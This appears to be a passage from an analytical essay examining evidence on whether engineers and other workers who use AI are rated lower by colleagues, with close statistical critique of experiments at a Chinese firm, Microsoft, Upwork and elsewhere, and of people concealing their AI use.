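The company's reviewers, by contrast, rated women lower without speaking to them. These reviewers were working engineers in China, not students, and may have had stronger ideas about who can code. A statement that the author is a woman may also be harder to overlook than a first name. The results from the practice platform are a reason not to assume that a woman's name on code lowers ratings everywhere.

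### Older engineers

The heavier penalty for older engineers is a prediction from theory, although HR Reporter wrote that the penalty hit more older workers than younger ones. The experiment can't show this, because it varied the author's gender and AI use but not age. The company study covered age only in the usage records and the survey, neither of which measured what reviewers thought of an older engineer who used AI.

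The theory doesn't clearly predict a larger penalty for older engineers, either. Age lowers an engineer's status if colleagues assume that older people can't keep up with new technology, and the pushback against older engineers at Google is consistent with that. But older engineers also tend to have more senior titles, and at Microsoft a very senior title raised ratings of identical code and its author. A 50-year-old principal engineer might therefore gain more respect from the title than they lose because of their age.

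The company's split at age 32 makes the prediction harder still to apply, because reviewers are unlikely to hold a stereotype about 33-year-olds.

### Experiments that found no difference

Outside software, two experiments varied the gender and age of the person using AI, and neither found that the penalty depended on them.

In the second experiment by Reif and colleagues, which used 384 different descriptions, the penalty appeared whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. According to Dolan, this surprised Reif, who had thought people might judge a 25-year-old who used AI differently from someone over 40.

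This experiment could have missed a gender difference as large as the one in the company experiment, which was 0.21 standard deviations. If each of the 1,215 participants rated one employee, the margin of error on a gender difference would be about 0.24 standard deviations.

In the other experiment, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues used advertisements for family doctors. They recruited participants in November 2025 to approximate the US adult population by age, gender and race. Each participant saw three advertisements, for a White, a Black and an Asian doctor. The doctors shared a gender and age group, and either all used AI for diagnosis and treatment or all said they never did.

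AI use lowered the doctors' competence ratings by almost half a standard deviation. The researchers tested whether the doctor's gender, age or race changed this effect or the effect of AI use on nine other outcomes, including warmth and willingness to book an appointment. None of the three made a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Judging by the published statistics, the results for gender and age would not have been significant even without the correction, because their largest F was 3.61 and a comparison of two groups needs about 3.85.

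However, this study had much the same weakness as the company experiment, because it had about as many participants (1,030). If the penalty for using AI had been 0.21 standard deviations larger for female doctors than for male doctors, a study of this size would have missed the difference about 60% of the time. These two experiments don't support the idea that women and older people face a larger penalty for using AI, but they can't rule out a difference as large as the one reported at the company.

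The experiment at Microsoft can't show whether the penalty is larger for women. Butler and colleagues deliberately kept gender ambiguous by naming the authors Reese, Skylar, Leslie and Pat and using profile pictures that could belong to a man or a woman.

Gai told HR Reporter that the argument also applies to racial minorities and people with disabilities. The little evidence on race doesn't fit this claim well. In an unplanned analysis, Reis and colleagues found that White and Asian participants' ratings of warmth fell most when the AI user was a White doctor, while Black participants' ratings fell most when the user was an Asian doctor. The effect was small and only just significant (p = .044), but it isn't the pattern we would expect if low-status groups simply faced larger penalties.

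### The poll about Emily and James

The best-known evidence outside software that women face a larger penalty comes from a poll by Zehra Chatoo's consultancy, Code For Good Now. The poll showed 1,000 British adults the same CV for a marketing job and told them that the applicant had used AI to write it. Half saw the name Emily Clarke and half saw James Clarke. *The AI judgment penalty* reports that people were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's and twice as likely to doubt her competence. Gen Z men were 3.5 times as likely to call her CV weak.

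*AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) quotes one respondent who complained that Emily "can't even write a CV herself" and another who thought that James "just needed a bit of help". These remarks suggest that some people judged the same use of AI differently, but they are only two comments selected from a thousand responses.

The bigger problem is that every CV came with the AI label. The poll would show the same gap if people simply preferred James and the label made no difference. To show that the AI label hurts women more, Chatoo would have needed two more groups who saw the CV without it. The name alone may not have mattered much, since Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre cite recent studies in which most firms showed negligible bias against female names. However, members of the public may be less careful than recruiters.

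Relative figures such as "22% more likely" are also hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. If 18% of people doubted James and 22% doubted Emily, Emily would be 22% more likely to be doubted, but a 4-point gap between two groups of 500 could easily be chance. A sample of 1,000 British adults would contain only about 100 Gen Z men, so about 50 would have seen each CV.

The gap between the ratings of James's and Emily's CVs is harder to dismiss. Pringle reports a 97% approval rating for James's, while 76% rated Emily's strong. Pringle doesn't make clear whether these figures cover all respondents or only Gen Z men, but a 21-point gap is too wide to be chance in either case. The poll is therefore decent evidence that people judged Emily more harshly, though it only weakly supports AI as the reason. Code For Good Now also sells a training programme on the problem its poll describes.

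The finding has spread nonetheless. *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, cites it as part of a "double bind" in which women fall behind without AI and pay a penalty for using it. The report adds that men get more praise for using AI. Lean In's survey found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to receive such praise. But men in that survey also used AI more often, so their managers had more AI use to praise.

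### Does male-dominated work explain it?

If women face a larger penalty because reviewers expect less of them in software, the difference should shrink in mixed occupations and reverse where men are the minority. Gai expects such a reversal for a small group of men in a female-dominated workplace. A meta-analysis of 53 papers from before AI, cited by Terrell and colleagues, gives this some support. In it, men and women both tended to get lower ratings when they applied for jobs associated with the other sex. So a male nurse who used AI might face as large a penalty as a female engineer.

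The studies of AI users fit this pattern loosely. The difference appeared among software engineers, at a company where about seven in eight were men, but not among family doctors or across the mix of jobs that Reif and colleagues described. Emily's poor ratings fit less well, because marketing is not an especially male field. The studies also differ in country, participants and the kind of AI use described, and any of these could matter more than the share of men in the job.

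A better test would vary the occupation within a single experiment. *Judging AI at Work*, presented at a conference in August 2026, does this. Participants read a mock performance review of a man or a woman who works as an IT manager or a social media manager. The employee uses AI for administrative tasks, for generating content, or not at all. Participants judge the employee's competence, motivation and ethics, and estimate the employee's likelihood of promotion and expected salary.

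In the pretest, participants thought men in male-dominated roles deserved more pay and promotion when they used AI to generate content. They were more likely to see women in IT as gaining an unfair advantage. This would make sense if male-dominated work were the cause, but participants were also suspicious of women in IT who used no AI, so AI can't have been the reason in those cases. A pretest is a small trial run that researchers use to check their materials, so the pattern may not hold in the full experiment.

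Women in male-dominated work could also face a larger penalty simply because more of their reviewers are men. Half of the reviewers in the company experiment were women, but most of the colleagues who review a female engineer's code at that company are men. If male non-adopters are as harsh as they seemed, she may lose more than 0.83 points in practice. This might not hold elsewhere, because Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre found about the same gender gap in practice interviews whether a man or a woman was judging.

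An experiment could test Gai's prediction by having people judge both engineers and nurses. If women in engineering and men in nursing faced an equally large extra penalty, about 2,750 participants would be enough to detect the reversal reliably. If women in engineering faced the extra penalty but neither sex did in nursing, the contrast would be half as large, and the experiment would need about 11,000 participants.

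## Expecting a penalty: avoiding AI and hiding its use

Women could avoid AI because they expect reviewers to penalise them for using it, whether or not reviewers are harder on women. The last two premises of Gai, Hou and Tu's argument are that engineers anticipate a penalty and that anticipating it keeps them from using the tool. The company survey gives both premises some support, but most engineers expected little or no penalty. An experiment with freelancers provides better evidence that people use less AI when someone is watching.

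### What 919 engineers expected

The researchers asked 919 of the company's engineers, 439 of them women, to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability after learning that they used AI for coding. According to Çıtak, women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75, while engineers aged 32 and over averaged 1.96 and younger engineers 1.77. Both differences are statistically significant (p = .009 and .021) but small, at 0.17 and 0.15 standard deviations.

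The overall average was about 1.85, less than one point above the bottom of the scale, so the typical engineer disagreed fairly firmly that using AI would hurt them with their manager. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 1.2. With that spread and such a low average, at most about 15% of the engineers could have answered above the midpoint of 4.

Engineers may have been more worried than their answers suggest. The company had promoted the assistant for a year, so agreeing with the statement meant suggesting that one's manager didn't share the company's view of it. The statement also didn't cover colleagues, so an engineer who trusted her manager but feared what her reviewers would think could honestly have answered 1.

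Engineers who expected a penalty used the tool less. Adoption was 61% among those who expected a minimal penalty and 33% among those who answered above 4. The odds ratio for each extra point was 0.76, and it barely changed, to 0.77, when the researchers controlled for other perceptions, such as how hard the tool seemed to learn.

The difference between 61% and 33% is large, but few engineers were in the second group. If the company could bring every engineer's answer down to 1, the average answer would fall by 0.85 points. If the whole association is causal, that would raise the log-odds of adoption (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.85 × 0.27, or 0.23, and company-wide uptake from 41% to about 47%. More than half of the engineers would still never have tried the assistant.

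The survey respondents were also unusually likely to have adopted the tool. The published figures imply that about 55% had done so, whereas the company-wide rates for men and women would predict about 37%. Engineers may have answered the survey after more of their colleagues had tried the tool, or those who avoided it may have been less willing to answer questions about it.

### How much of the gender gap the expectation explains

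Gai, Hou and Tu used a mediation analysis to test whether the anticipated penalty helped to explain why women adopted the tool less. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between two things, here gender and adoption, runs through a third. It multiplies two numbers:

- Women's answers were 0.21 points higher than men's.
- Each extra point lowered the log-odds of adoption by 0.27.
- The part of the gender gap that runs through the anticipated penalty is therefore 0.21 × 0.27 = 0.057.

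The 95% range in Çıtak's summary runs from 0.01 to 0.11, so the analysis only just detected an effect. According to the summary, the anticipated penalty "partially explained" the gap, which could mean a small part of it or nearly all of it.

Women's greater expectation of a penalty accounts for roughly 11% of the company-wide gap in adoption between men and women (95% range 2% to 21%). Adoption was 43% among men and 31% among women, a gap of 0.52 in log-odds, of which the expected penalty accounts for 0.057. If women had expected no more of a penalty than men did, their adoption would have been about 32% instead of 31%.

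This estimate could be too low for two reasons. The gender gap among the survey respondents may have been smaller than the company-wide gap, so 0.057 would be a larger part of it. Answers to a single question are also noisy, which makes the link between fear and adoption look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in the answers was noise, the true coefficient would be twice as large and the share of the gap would be about a fifth.

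The same calculation gives about a quarter for the age gap, mainly because that gap was smaller. The range is very wide, from about 5% to more than half.

Gai, Hou and Tu concluded that the anticipated penalty explained the gaps better than other perceptions did. This can be true even if the penalty explained only a small share of them, as long as the other perceptions explained even less. Most of the gender gap must have come from something else, or from fears that this question didn't capture.

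### Does fear prevent use, or does use remove fear?

A higher anticipated penalty "is associated with lower rates of AI adoption", according to the working paper, as quoted by HR Reporter. But using AI could also lower the penalty that engineers expect. For example, a mildly worried engineer might try the assistant, mention it to her manager and find that nothing happens. Her answer about the expected penalty would then drop from 3 to 1 because she used the tool.

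Even a small effect of this kind could produce the survey's result. The coefficient and the spread of the answers imply that non-adopters averaged only about 0.4 points higher than adopters. If using the assistant lowered people's answers by that much on average, the whole association could arise even if fear had deterred no one.

A third factor could also affect both fear of a penalty and use of AI. An engineer who thinks AI is for weak programmers won't use it, and may assume that the manager agrees. Or the manager may actually dislike the tool and tell the team not to use it. The controls for learning cost and other perceptions don't account for either possibility. Nor does the mediation analysis, because it assumes that the anticipated penalty comes before adoption.

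But reverse causation is a poor explanation for the difference between men and women. Women were 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used the assistant. If using it lowers a person's answer by 0.4 points, this gap in use would make women's average only about 0.05 points higher than men's. The actual difference was 0.21 points, so women probably had some other reason to expect a larger penalty.

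The company could have learned more by asking engineers what they expected before it installed the assistant, then recording who used it. An experiment that changed only whether an evaluator could see the AI use would be better still.

### An experiment that made AI use visible

David Almog of Northwestern University ran such an experiment for *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to label 50 blurred images each. For every image, the worker first chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI's recommendation. Workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their choice, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog measured AI reliance as the share of all images on which the worker switched.

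The job paid $10, and workers knew that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. Almog told all of them that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI, so they had no reason to prove that they could do it without the AI.

Almog assigned workers at random to three conditions, which differed only in what they believed the specialist would know:

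| Condition | What the specialist would know | AI reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Public | Accuracy and AI reliance | 26.5% | 76.3% |
| Public with information | The same, plus an assurance that all the workers had strong track records | 25.9% | 76.5% |

Across the two public conditions, reliance fell by about a seventh, to 26.2%, and accuracy fell to 76.4%. Workers gave worse answers to avoid being seen taking advice, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy.

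They tried to compensate by spending about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They didn't become better at spotting bad advice either, and their choices of which recommendations to turn down were about as good as random ones. When Almog took the private group's results and reversed 14% of their switches at random, the average accuracy gain from AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain in the public conditions (20.3).

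Almog had expected the assurance about track records to help, but it made no detectable difference. Workers often explained afterwards that the assurance raised the specialist's expectations, and that they used less AI to try to meet them. This is discouraging for managers who hope to remove the fear by telling engineers that everyone already knows how good they are, although one sentence in the instructions is a weak substitute for years of working together.

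To find out what workers thought AI use would reveal about them, Almog let them choose whether their public Upwork feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the private condition, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the public conditions, where workers believed the feedback would also show whether they had used more AI than average. The difference suggests that workers feared seeming unsure of themselves, but Almog had also reminded those in the public conditions that heavy AI use might worry future employers. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups.

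### Was it worth using less AI?

Avoiding AI might have been sensible if the specialist was going to mark workers down for it. Almog sets out the choice in a simple model. Call the worker's confidence in their own answer *p* and the AI's reliability *κ*. In private, the worker should switch whenever

*p < κ*

If each switch also costs the worker a penalty worth *λ* correct answers, they should switch only when

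*p < κ − λ*

Some of these workers later scored each other's profiles. Each percentage point of AI reliance lowered a score by 0.36 times as much as a percentage point of accuracy raised it, which suggests a value for *λ*. If *λ* is 0.36 and *κ* is 0.85, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure that a blurred shape is a bear should therefore accept the AI's answer of "dog" in private but stick with "bear" in public.

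But the workers lost more accuracy than avoiding this penalty could justify. Their reliance fell by 4.3 points and their accuracy by 2.7, so they lost about 0.63 correct answers for each switch they avoided. By their own scoring of each other, the penalty for a switch was equivalent to only 0.36 correct answers, so they would have done better to work as if nobody could see. Perhaps they feared that the specialist would be harsher than they were, or they couldn't tell which recommendations they could safely ignore.

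An earlier version of *Barriers to AI Adoption* describes a companion study with a different group of participants, in which other people's impressions of them had no financial consequences. Participants still took less advice from the AI when they worried about how they would look, which lowered their chances of a bonus.

Almog found no evidence that men and women responded differently to being watched. But about two-thirds of the workers were women, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 6 points on the difference between the sexes. The average effect was only 4.3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a meaningful gender difference.

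### From labelling images to writing code

Almog's result makes the fifth premise more believable, because it shows that concern about an evaluator can by itself reduce AI use. It does less to explain why 59% of the company's engineers never tried the assistant. The freelancers saw a recommendation on every image, so they couldn't avoid trying the AI. They used it somewhat less when someone could see, but the experiment couldn't test whether being seen would stop people from trying AI at all.

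Taking a recommendation also differs from writing code with AI. A freelancer who switches from "bear" to "dog" is abandoning an earlier answer, which can easily look like a lack of confidence. An engineer who lets the assistant finish a line usually hasn't written a version of their own to abandon. Colleagues are more likely to wonder whether the engineer could have written the line at all, so engineers may worry more than the freelancers did about seeming unskilled.

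The freelancers also knew that Almog was counting every switch, whereas an engineer can often use the assistant without telling anyone. But whether they can hide it depends on who sees the usage records. The company logged how many prompts each engineer sent, and anyone who thought their manager could see those logs would have had to avoid the tool to be safe.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. Almog had told the specialist to consider only accuracy on one task, and the freelancers knew this. Managers judge engineers on many things and may give them different work next year, so looking capable without help could matter more to engineers.

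### Using AI and keeping quiet about it

Gai told HR Reporter that if an employer made people report their AI use, some would stop using it and others would lie about how much they used. Fear of a penalty can lead to both responses. Avoiding AI means losing whatever it would have added to the work. People who hide their use keep that benefit, but their colleagues can't learn from them or know which work needs a closer check.

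Hiding AI use can also make an engineer look like a non-user in company records. An engineer who pasted questions into a chatbot at home, instead of using the company's assistant, would have counted among the 59%. Some software professionals do work this way. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, five of the eight participants whose employers banned generative AI admitted to using it anyway, and three used it on their own laptops. They were hiding from a ban, though, whereas the Chinese company was promoting its tool.

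*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how people hide AI use. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, marketing, research and software who all used generative AI at work at least weekly. Many removed signs of AI from their work, and the researchers distinguish two motives for doing so.

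One motive was fear of being judged. A trainee solicitor said that older colleagues looked down on AI and wanted people to search through books, so it was best not to mention the faster method. The other motive was quality. A marketing coordinator didn't feel confident passing on whatever ChatGPT gave her and wanted to put her "own personal stamp" on it. She would have rewritten the text even if nobody disapproved of AI. Some participants had both motives, and several took pride in the result, because finding and fixing the AI's mistakes proved to them that they knew their job.

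Code can also reveal AI use. A software engineer in the study pointed out that ChatGPT adds far more comments than developers normally do. An engineer who deletes the extra comments may be hiding the AI's help or just tidying up, and the finished code would look the same either way.

Getting credit was another reason to hide AI use. One participant used AI to fix a colleague's Excel formula and didn't tell her. She thought he was a genius, and he liked being the person people came to for help. Unlike Almog's freelancers, who were trying to avoid looking worse, he looked better than he would have if he had told her.

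Much of the silence about AI use had nothing to do with reputation. The same software engineer said that where he worked, nobody cared how a job got done. Another compared using AI to pressing individual keys, which no one would discuss with a colleague. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) separates freelancers who tell clients about their AI use without prompting from those who disclose it only when asked and those who don't disclose it at all. An engineer who would disclose her AI use if asked isn't deceiving anyone, but colleagues who don't ask may know as little about it as if she were hiding it.

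Hiding AI use may also prolong the penalty. If skilled users remove every trace, colleagues notice AI mainly when someone has used it badly. One of Xia and colleagues' participants, who wrote bids for contracts, could spot answers that her co-workers had pasted straight from ChatGPT, and she took them as evidence that AI wasn't yet good enough for the job. She wouldn't have noticed the co-workers who used it carefully. A reviewer with the same experience could come to believe that only weak engineers use AI, even if strong ones use it just as much.

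### What hiding does to surveys of AI use

Most estimates of how many people use AI come from asking them. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, point out that these estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. To see whether embarrassment was the cause, they asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use. Researchers commonly ask about peers when a topic is sensitive, since people may be franker about their friends than about themselves. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did.

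Ling, Kale and Imas then showed the results to other students and asked what could explain the gap. These students mostly mentioned shame and worry that others would think them not competent enough to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* Imas concluded in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true figure was probably close to 90%, but acknowledged that the researchers had no record of what students actually did.

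At least part of the gap could exist without anyone hiding their AI use. Imas said the second question was about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does, and everyone could truthfully answer yes. Heavy users are also easier to notice than people who rarely open a chatbot. The students' explanations don't settle whether others hid their use, because they were guessing at other people's reasons. It's plausible that some students did, but the 30-point gap is a poor measure of how many.

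If people do hide it, the effect on a survey is easy to work out:

*reported use = actual use × share of users who admit it*

If 90% of students used AI and 60% said so, a third of the users were hiding it. The distortion is worse when one group hides its use more than another. Suppose 80% of both men and women use AI at work, but 95% of the male users admit it and only 85% of the female users do. A survey would find that 76% of men and 68% of women use AI, an 8-point gender gap that doesn't exist. Underreporting could therefore explain survey gaps of a few points between men and women, but not the company's 12-point gap, which came from usage logs.

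Imas also expects people to exaggerate their AI use where employers encourage it, so a very high figure from a company that promotes AI may be inflated. Surveys may also miss some of the ways people use AI. *Configuration Work* (2025), which studied how people use language models in their jobs, describes a climate of self-censorship in which workers withhold the uses they consider most problematic.

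Surveys about whether people disclose their AI use depend on honest answers. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 53% of employees did not disclose their AI use to their employers. In spring 2026, Atlassian surveyed 1,006 American office workers for *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* and found that 94% had used AI in the past month and nearly 80% were open about it with managers and peers. People have probably become more open as AI has spread, but anyone still hiding it from their boss might well hide it from a survey too. Researchers can't always correct for this, because techniques for getting honest answers sometimes confuse respondents or make the topic seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of how people shade their answers to look good.

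Engineers hiding their AI use could explain part of the company survey's main result, if the researchers relied on them to report whether they had used the assistant. Those who most feared their manager's opinion would have had the most reason to deny using it. If 61% of this group had used the assistant and 46% of those users denied it, reported adoption would be 33%, as in the survey. Engineers are unlikely to have lied that much about a tool the company wanted them to use, but even a little lying would exaggerate the link between fear and avoidance. Matching each engineer's answer to the usage logs would remove the problem.

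## When the penalty disappears: reviewers who use AI themselves

Whether engineers have reason to hide AI use depends on who reviews their code. In the company experiment, reviewers who had never used the assistant rated an author 0.90 points lower when AI had supposedly helped. Reviewers who had used it gave almost the same ratings either way. Butler and colleagues put the two drops at 0.46 and 0.02 standard deviations. The penalty may therefore fade as more reviewers use AI themselves.

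### Adopters and non-adopters at the company

Çıtak tests each group of reviewers separately but doesn't test the difference between them. The published figures imply that about 690 reviewers were non-adopters and 336 were adopters, which is enough for a rough test. The difference is 0.86 points, with a standard error of about 0.27. Chance would produce a difference that large well under 1% of the time. The evidence that non-adopters are harsher is therefore much stronger than the evidence that women face a larger penalty.

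The result for adopters alone is less precise. The ratings they gave fell by about 0.04 points when AI was used, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true penalty could be nearly half a point.

However, many adopters at the company had hardly used the assistant to write code. So little use is unlikely to have changed how they judged their colleagues, so some of the split probably existed before the company installed the tool.

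Gai told HR Reporter that the penalty came mostly from senior male engineers who had not adopted AI. The published figures don't break reviewers down by rank. If Gai is right, though, the average penalty could understate the harm to careers, because senior engineers tend to have more say over promotions.

If the same split held in other workplaces, the average penalty would depend on the share of reviewers who use AI, *s*:

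*average penalty = 0.90 × (1 − s) + 0.04 × s*

At the company's overall adoption rate of 41%, this gives 0.55 points. If 97.8% of reviewers used AI, as at Microsoft, it would give 0.06 points, which is too small for most experiments to detect.

### The experiment at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues had 447 full-time Microsoft engineers each review four short pieces of code between 13 October and 10 November 2025. About half reviewed code at least once a day in their normal work. The stated author of each piece was either a Level 1 Engineer (a junior title) or a Principal Engineer (a very senior one). A commit message, the short note that accompanies a change, described the code and ended with a sentence on whether AI had helped to write it. Every participant saw code attributed to one AI user and one non-user at each level, and the researchers paired authors with code at random.

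To measure competence, the researchers combined a rating of the author's coding capabilities with how far participants agreed that the author was competent, skillful and masterful. They standardised the results, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

The AI label lowered rated competence by 0.034 units, with a 95% range from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. The average penalty at the Chinese company, about 0.28 in these units, is well outside that range. The smaller penalty for men there, about 0.19, is also outside it, which matters because the Microsoft authors had no clear gender and reviewers may have pictured most of them as men. The results are still consistent with a penalty a little under half the Chinese company's average.

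The label also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author's laziness, on whether reviewers would recommend the author for a job, or on how many comments they left. The formula above predicts a drop in rated competence of about 0.03 units, almost exactly what the researchers found, but the margin of error is so wide that the close match is partly luck.

| | Company experiment | Microsoft experiment |
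|---|---|---|
| Employer | Large Chinese technology company | Large US technology company |
| Reviewers | 1,026 engineers, one author each | 447 engineers, four authors each |
| Reviewers' own AI use | About a third had tried the company's assistant | 97.8% generated code with AI at least occasionally |
| Label | With or without AI assistance | AI used, or not used, to help generate the code |
| Author's gender | Man or woman | Ambiguous |
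| Code | One snippet, which reviewers rated fairly well | Four snippets, three with deliberate bugs |
| Stakes | Fictional author, no consequences | Fictional authors, no consequences |
| Pre-registered | Yes | No |
| Effect of AI on competence, in Microsoft's units | About −0.28 | −0.034 (−0.130 to +0.061) |

The Microsoft engineers were also comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing that they generated code with AI, averaging 6.17 on a seven-point scale. But most engineers at the Chinese company also disagreed that AI use would hurt them with their manager, and their colleagues still imposed a penalty. Engineers' comfort is therefore weak evidence that AI users face no penalty.

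Participants may also not have answered candidly. They emailed their results to a study coordinator at a company that sells AI coding tools, where four of the paper's seven authors work. This could have inflated the comfort ratings. It is less likely to have hidden a penalty, because a participant would have had to work out what the study was about and then adjust several ratings of each author they rated.

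### The penalty for a junior title

The same reviewers did react to the author's job title, rating a junior author's competence 0.178 units lower than a senior author's and identical code 0.148 units lower. They thought junior authors were less skillful, much less masterful and more likely to give up easily, but were no less willing to recommend them for a job. Senior and junior reviewers imposed about the same penalty, so it doesn't seem to come from senior engineers favouring other senior engineers.

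Butler and colleagues used this result to estimate how much of the pushback against junior engineers at Google came from bias. In the Google records, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing high pushback, which converts to a gap of 0.534 standard deviations. The 0.178 gap for identical code is a third of that. The comparison is rough because conflict during a review differs from a rating of competence, and the researchers treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

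The lower competence ratings for junior titles make the absence of an AI penalty more convincing. Participants saw each kind of label equally often, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected an AI penalty as large as the one for junior titles.

But the title was more visible than the AI label. It appeared with the author's name and photo in a header that stayed on screen, while the AI label was a sentence of plain text in the commit message. Engineers could have reacted to the title without reading the AI label.

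### Did reviewers miss the label?

Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the AI label, but some left written feedback after a review. AI was mentioned in 28 of 238 comments (12%) on code with the label and 7 of 236 (3%) on code without it, so at least some participants had clearly read the label. The share who read it was probably much higher than these figures suggest, because someone who reads a routine sentence about AI has little reason to mention it.

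If the label affected only the engineers who noticed it, and affected them as much as it did at the Chinese company, the average drop would be 0.28 multiplied by the share who noticed. That drop is within the experiment's range only if fewer than 46% noticed. The label took up much of a very short message, so it would be surprising if most engineers missed it, though people who review code every day may have learned to skim.

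The bugs in the code are another possible explanation. Discounting should reduce blame for bad code as well as credit for good code, and three of Microsoft's four snippets had bugs, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Leaving out the one snippet without deliberate bugs shrank the estimated drop from 0.034 to 0.018, which implies a drop of about 0.08 for that snippet alone. The margin of error on a single snippet is about 0.2, so for clean code the experiment can't rule out a penalty nearly as large as the company's. However, reviewers could only blame engineers for bugs they found, and some left no comments on buggy code until the researchers required at least one.

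The label may also have described too little AI use to bother anyone. At Microsoft, it named a human author whom AI had helped, whereas reviewers at the Chinese company apparently imagined that AI had done more than half of the work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that this kind of difference can matter, at least when the reviewers are AI models. Six models rated 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with only the statement about AI use changed. No model's ratings fell significantly when the statement described help with writing, coding or research, but every model gave lower ratings on average when it attributed all the work to AI. Human engineers might likewise accept AI that assists but object to an agent that writes the whole pull request. Butler and colleagues point out that coding agents now add a standard line naming themselves as co-authors, and that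 reviewers may react to it differently.

### Familiarity, self-interest and self-selection

If reviewers who use AI really are more lenient, the most flattering explanation is that they know the tools from experience. An engineer who has corrected an AI assistant's mistakes knows how much work is left for the human and won't assume that the tool did everything.

Self-interest would also explain these ratings, because a reviewer who uses AI every day can't treat it as a sign of incompetence without thinking less of themselves. Reif and colleagues found that people acting as hiring managers tended to choose candidates whose AI habits resembled their own, which fits both explanations.

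Alternatively, the lenient reviewers may have been lenient before they started using AI. Engineers who think AI is for weak programmers won't try it and will mark down anyone who does. If this self-selection explained the whole difference between adopters and non-adopters at the Chinese company, persuading the non-adopters to use AI wouldn't reduce the penalty, because they would still hold the same opinions.

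The Microsoft result is evidence against that. Almost every engineer there used AI, so the users must have included many who would have avoided it in 2024. If they had kept their low opinion of AI users, some of the penalty should have remained. The argument isn't conclusive, because Microsoft may hire people who are keener on technology than most, and engineers who disliked AI could have ignored the invitation to take part.

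Reviewers can also infer less about an engineer from AI use once everyone uses it. This could explain why Microsoft's reviewers imposed no penalty, but it doesn't explain the split between adopters and non-adopters at the Chinese company, since both groups worked in the same place and presumably knew equally well that AI users were a minority.

Using AI doesn't always make people lenient, though. The freelancers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* marked other workers down for relying on AI, although they had used it for the same task themselves. Almog suggests that they had avoided AI in public partly because they assumed the specialist thought as they did. These low ratings are evidence that neither familiarity nor self-interest fully explains leniency. But the freelancers were judging how often someone had relied on AI, not just whether they had used it.

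An experiment that Atlassian ran between 30 March and 7 April 2026 also found a penalty among people who were used to AI. In it, 961 American office workers judged an email summarising a business proposal. When a note disclosed that AI had helped, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the sender for a prominent project. They also rated the sender as ten times lazier, though this could be a small change if hardly anyone called the sender lazy without the note. Nearly all American office workers were using AI by then, so the penalty should have disappeared if wide use were enough to remove it.

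Approval seemed to make the difference in that experiment. Among participants who said their own teams celebrated AI use, the impression of laziness almost disappeared, and AI users seemed more efficient than people who hadn't mentioned AI. Participants weren't randomly assigned to those teams, which are most common in technology, so other differences may explain this pattern. Still, approval would reconcile the results, because Microsoft's engineers used AI at a company that wanted them to, whereas many office workers use it without knowing what their colleagues think.

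This explanation doesn't fit the company's non-adopters well, because their employer had promoted the assistant for a year and its official approval evidently didn't convince them. The evidence best fits the view that the penalty fades when reviewers use AI themselves and their immediate colleagues approve of it, but no experiment has separated the two effects. A company could do so by giving an AI tool to a random half of its non-users and having everyone rate identical code a few months later.

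Schilke and Reimann, whose experiments found that disclosing AI use reduces trust, expect that penalty to last even as AI spreads. For developers, at least, the conditions at Microsoft are becoming normal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers used AI daily. Among American employees overall, Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found that just over 27% used AI frequently by early 2026 and another 21% used it occasionally, so about half rarely or never did.

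### Employers that expect or reward AI use

Many technology companies now expect their employees to use AI. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, calls using AI well "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

In 2025, Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division, emailed managers that "AI is now a fundamental part of how we work". *No Longer Optional* (Davis, 2025), citing Business Insider, reports that she told them to consider employees' use of internal AI tools when reviewing their performance. The report appeared less than four months before the Microsoft experiment began. Some of the 447 engineers may have worked under managers with those instructions. If so, they had good reason to feel comfortable with a manager knowing they used AI, but also a reason to exaggerate their use.

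Meta went further. It told employees in 2025 to start documenting their "AI-driven impact", and by February 2026 it was grading them on how well they used AI, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). One employee built a leaderboard of the 250 people who used the most tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Munis (2026) reports that the leaderboard awarded titles such as "Token Legend".

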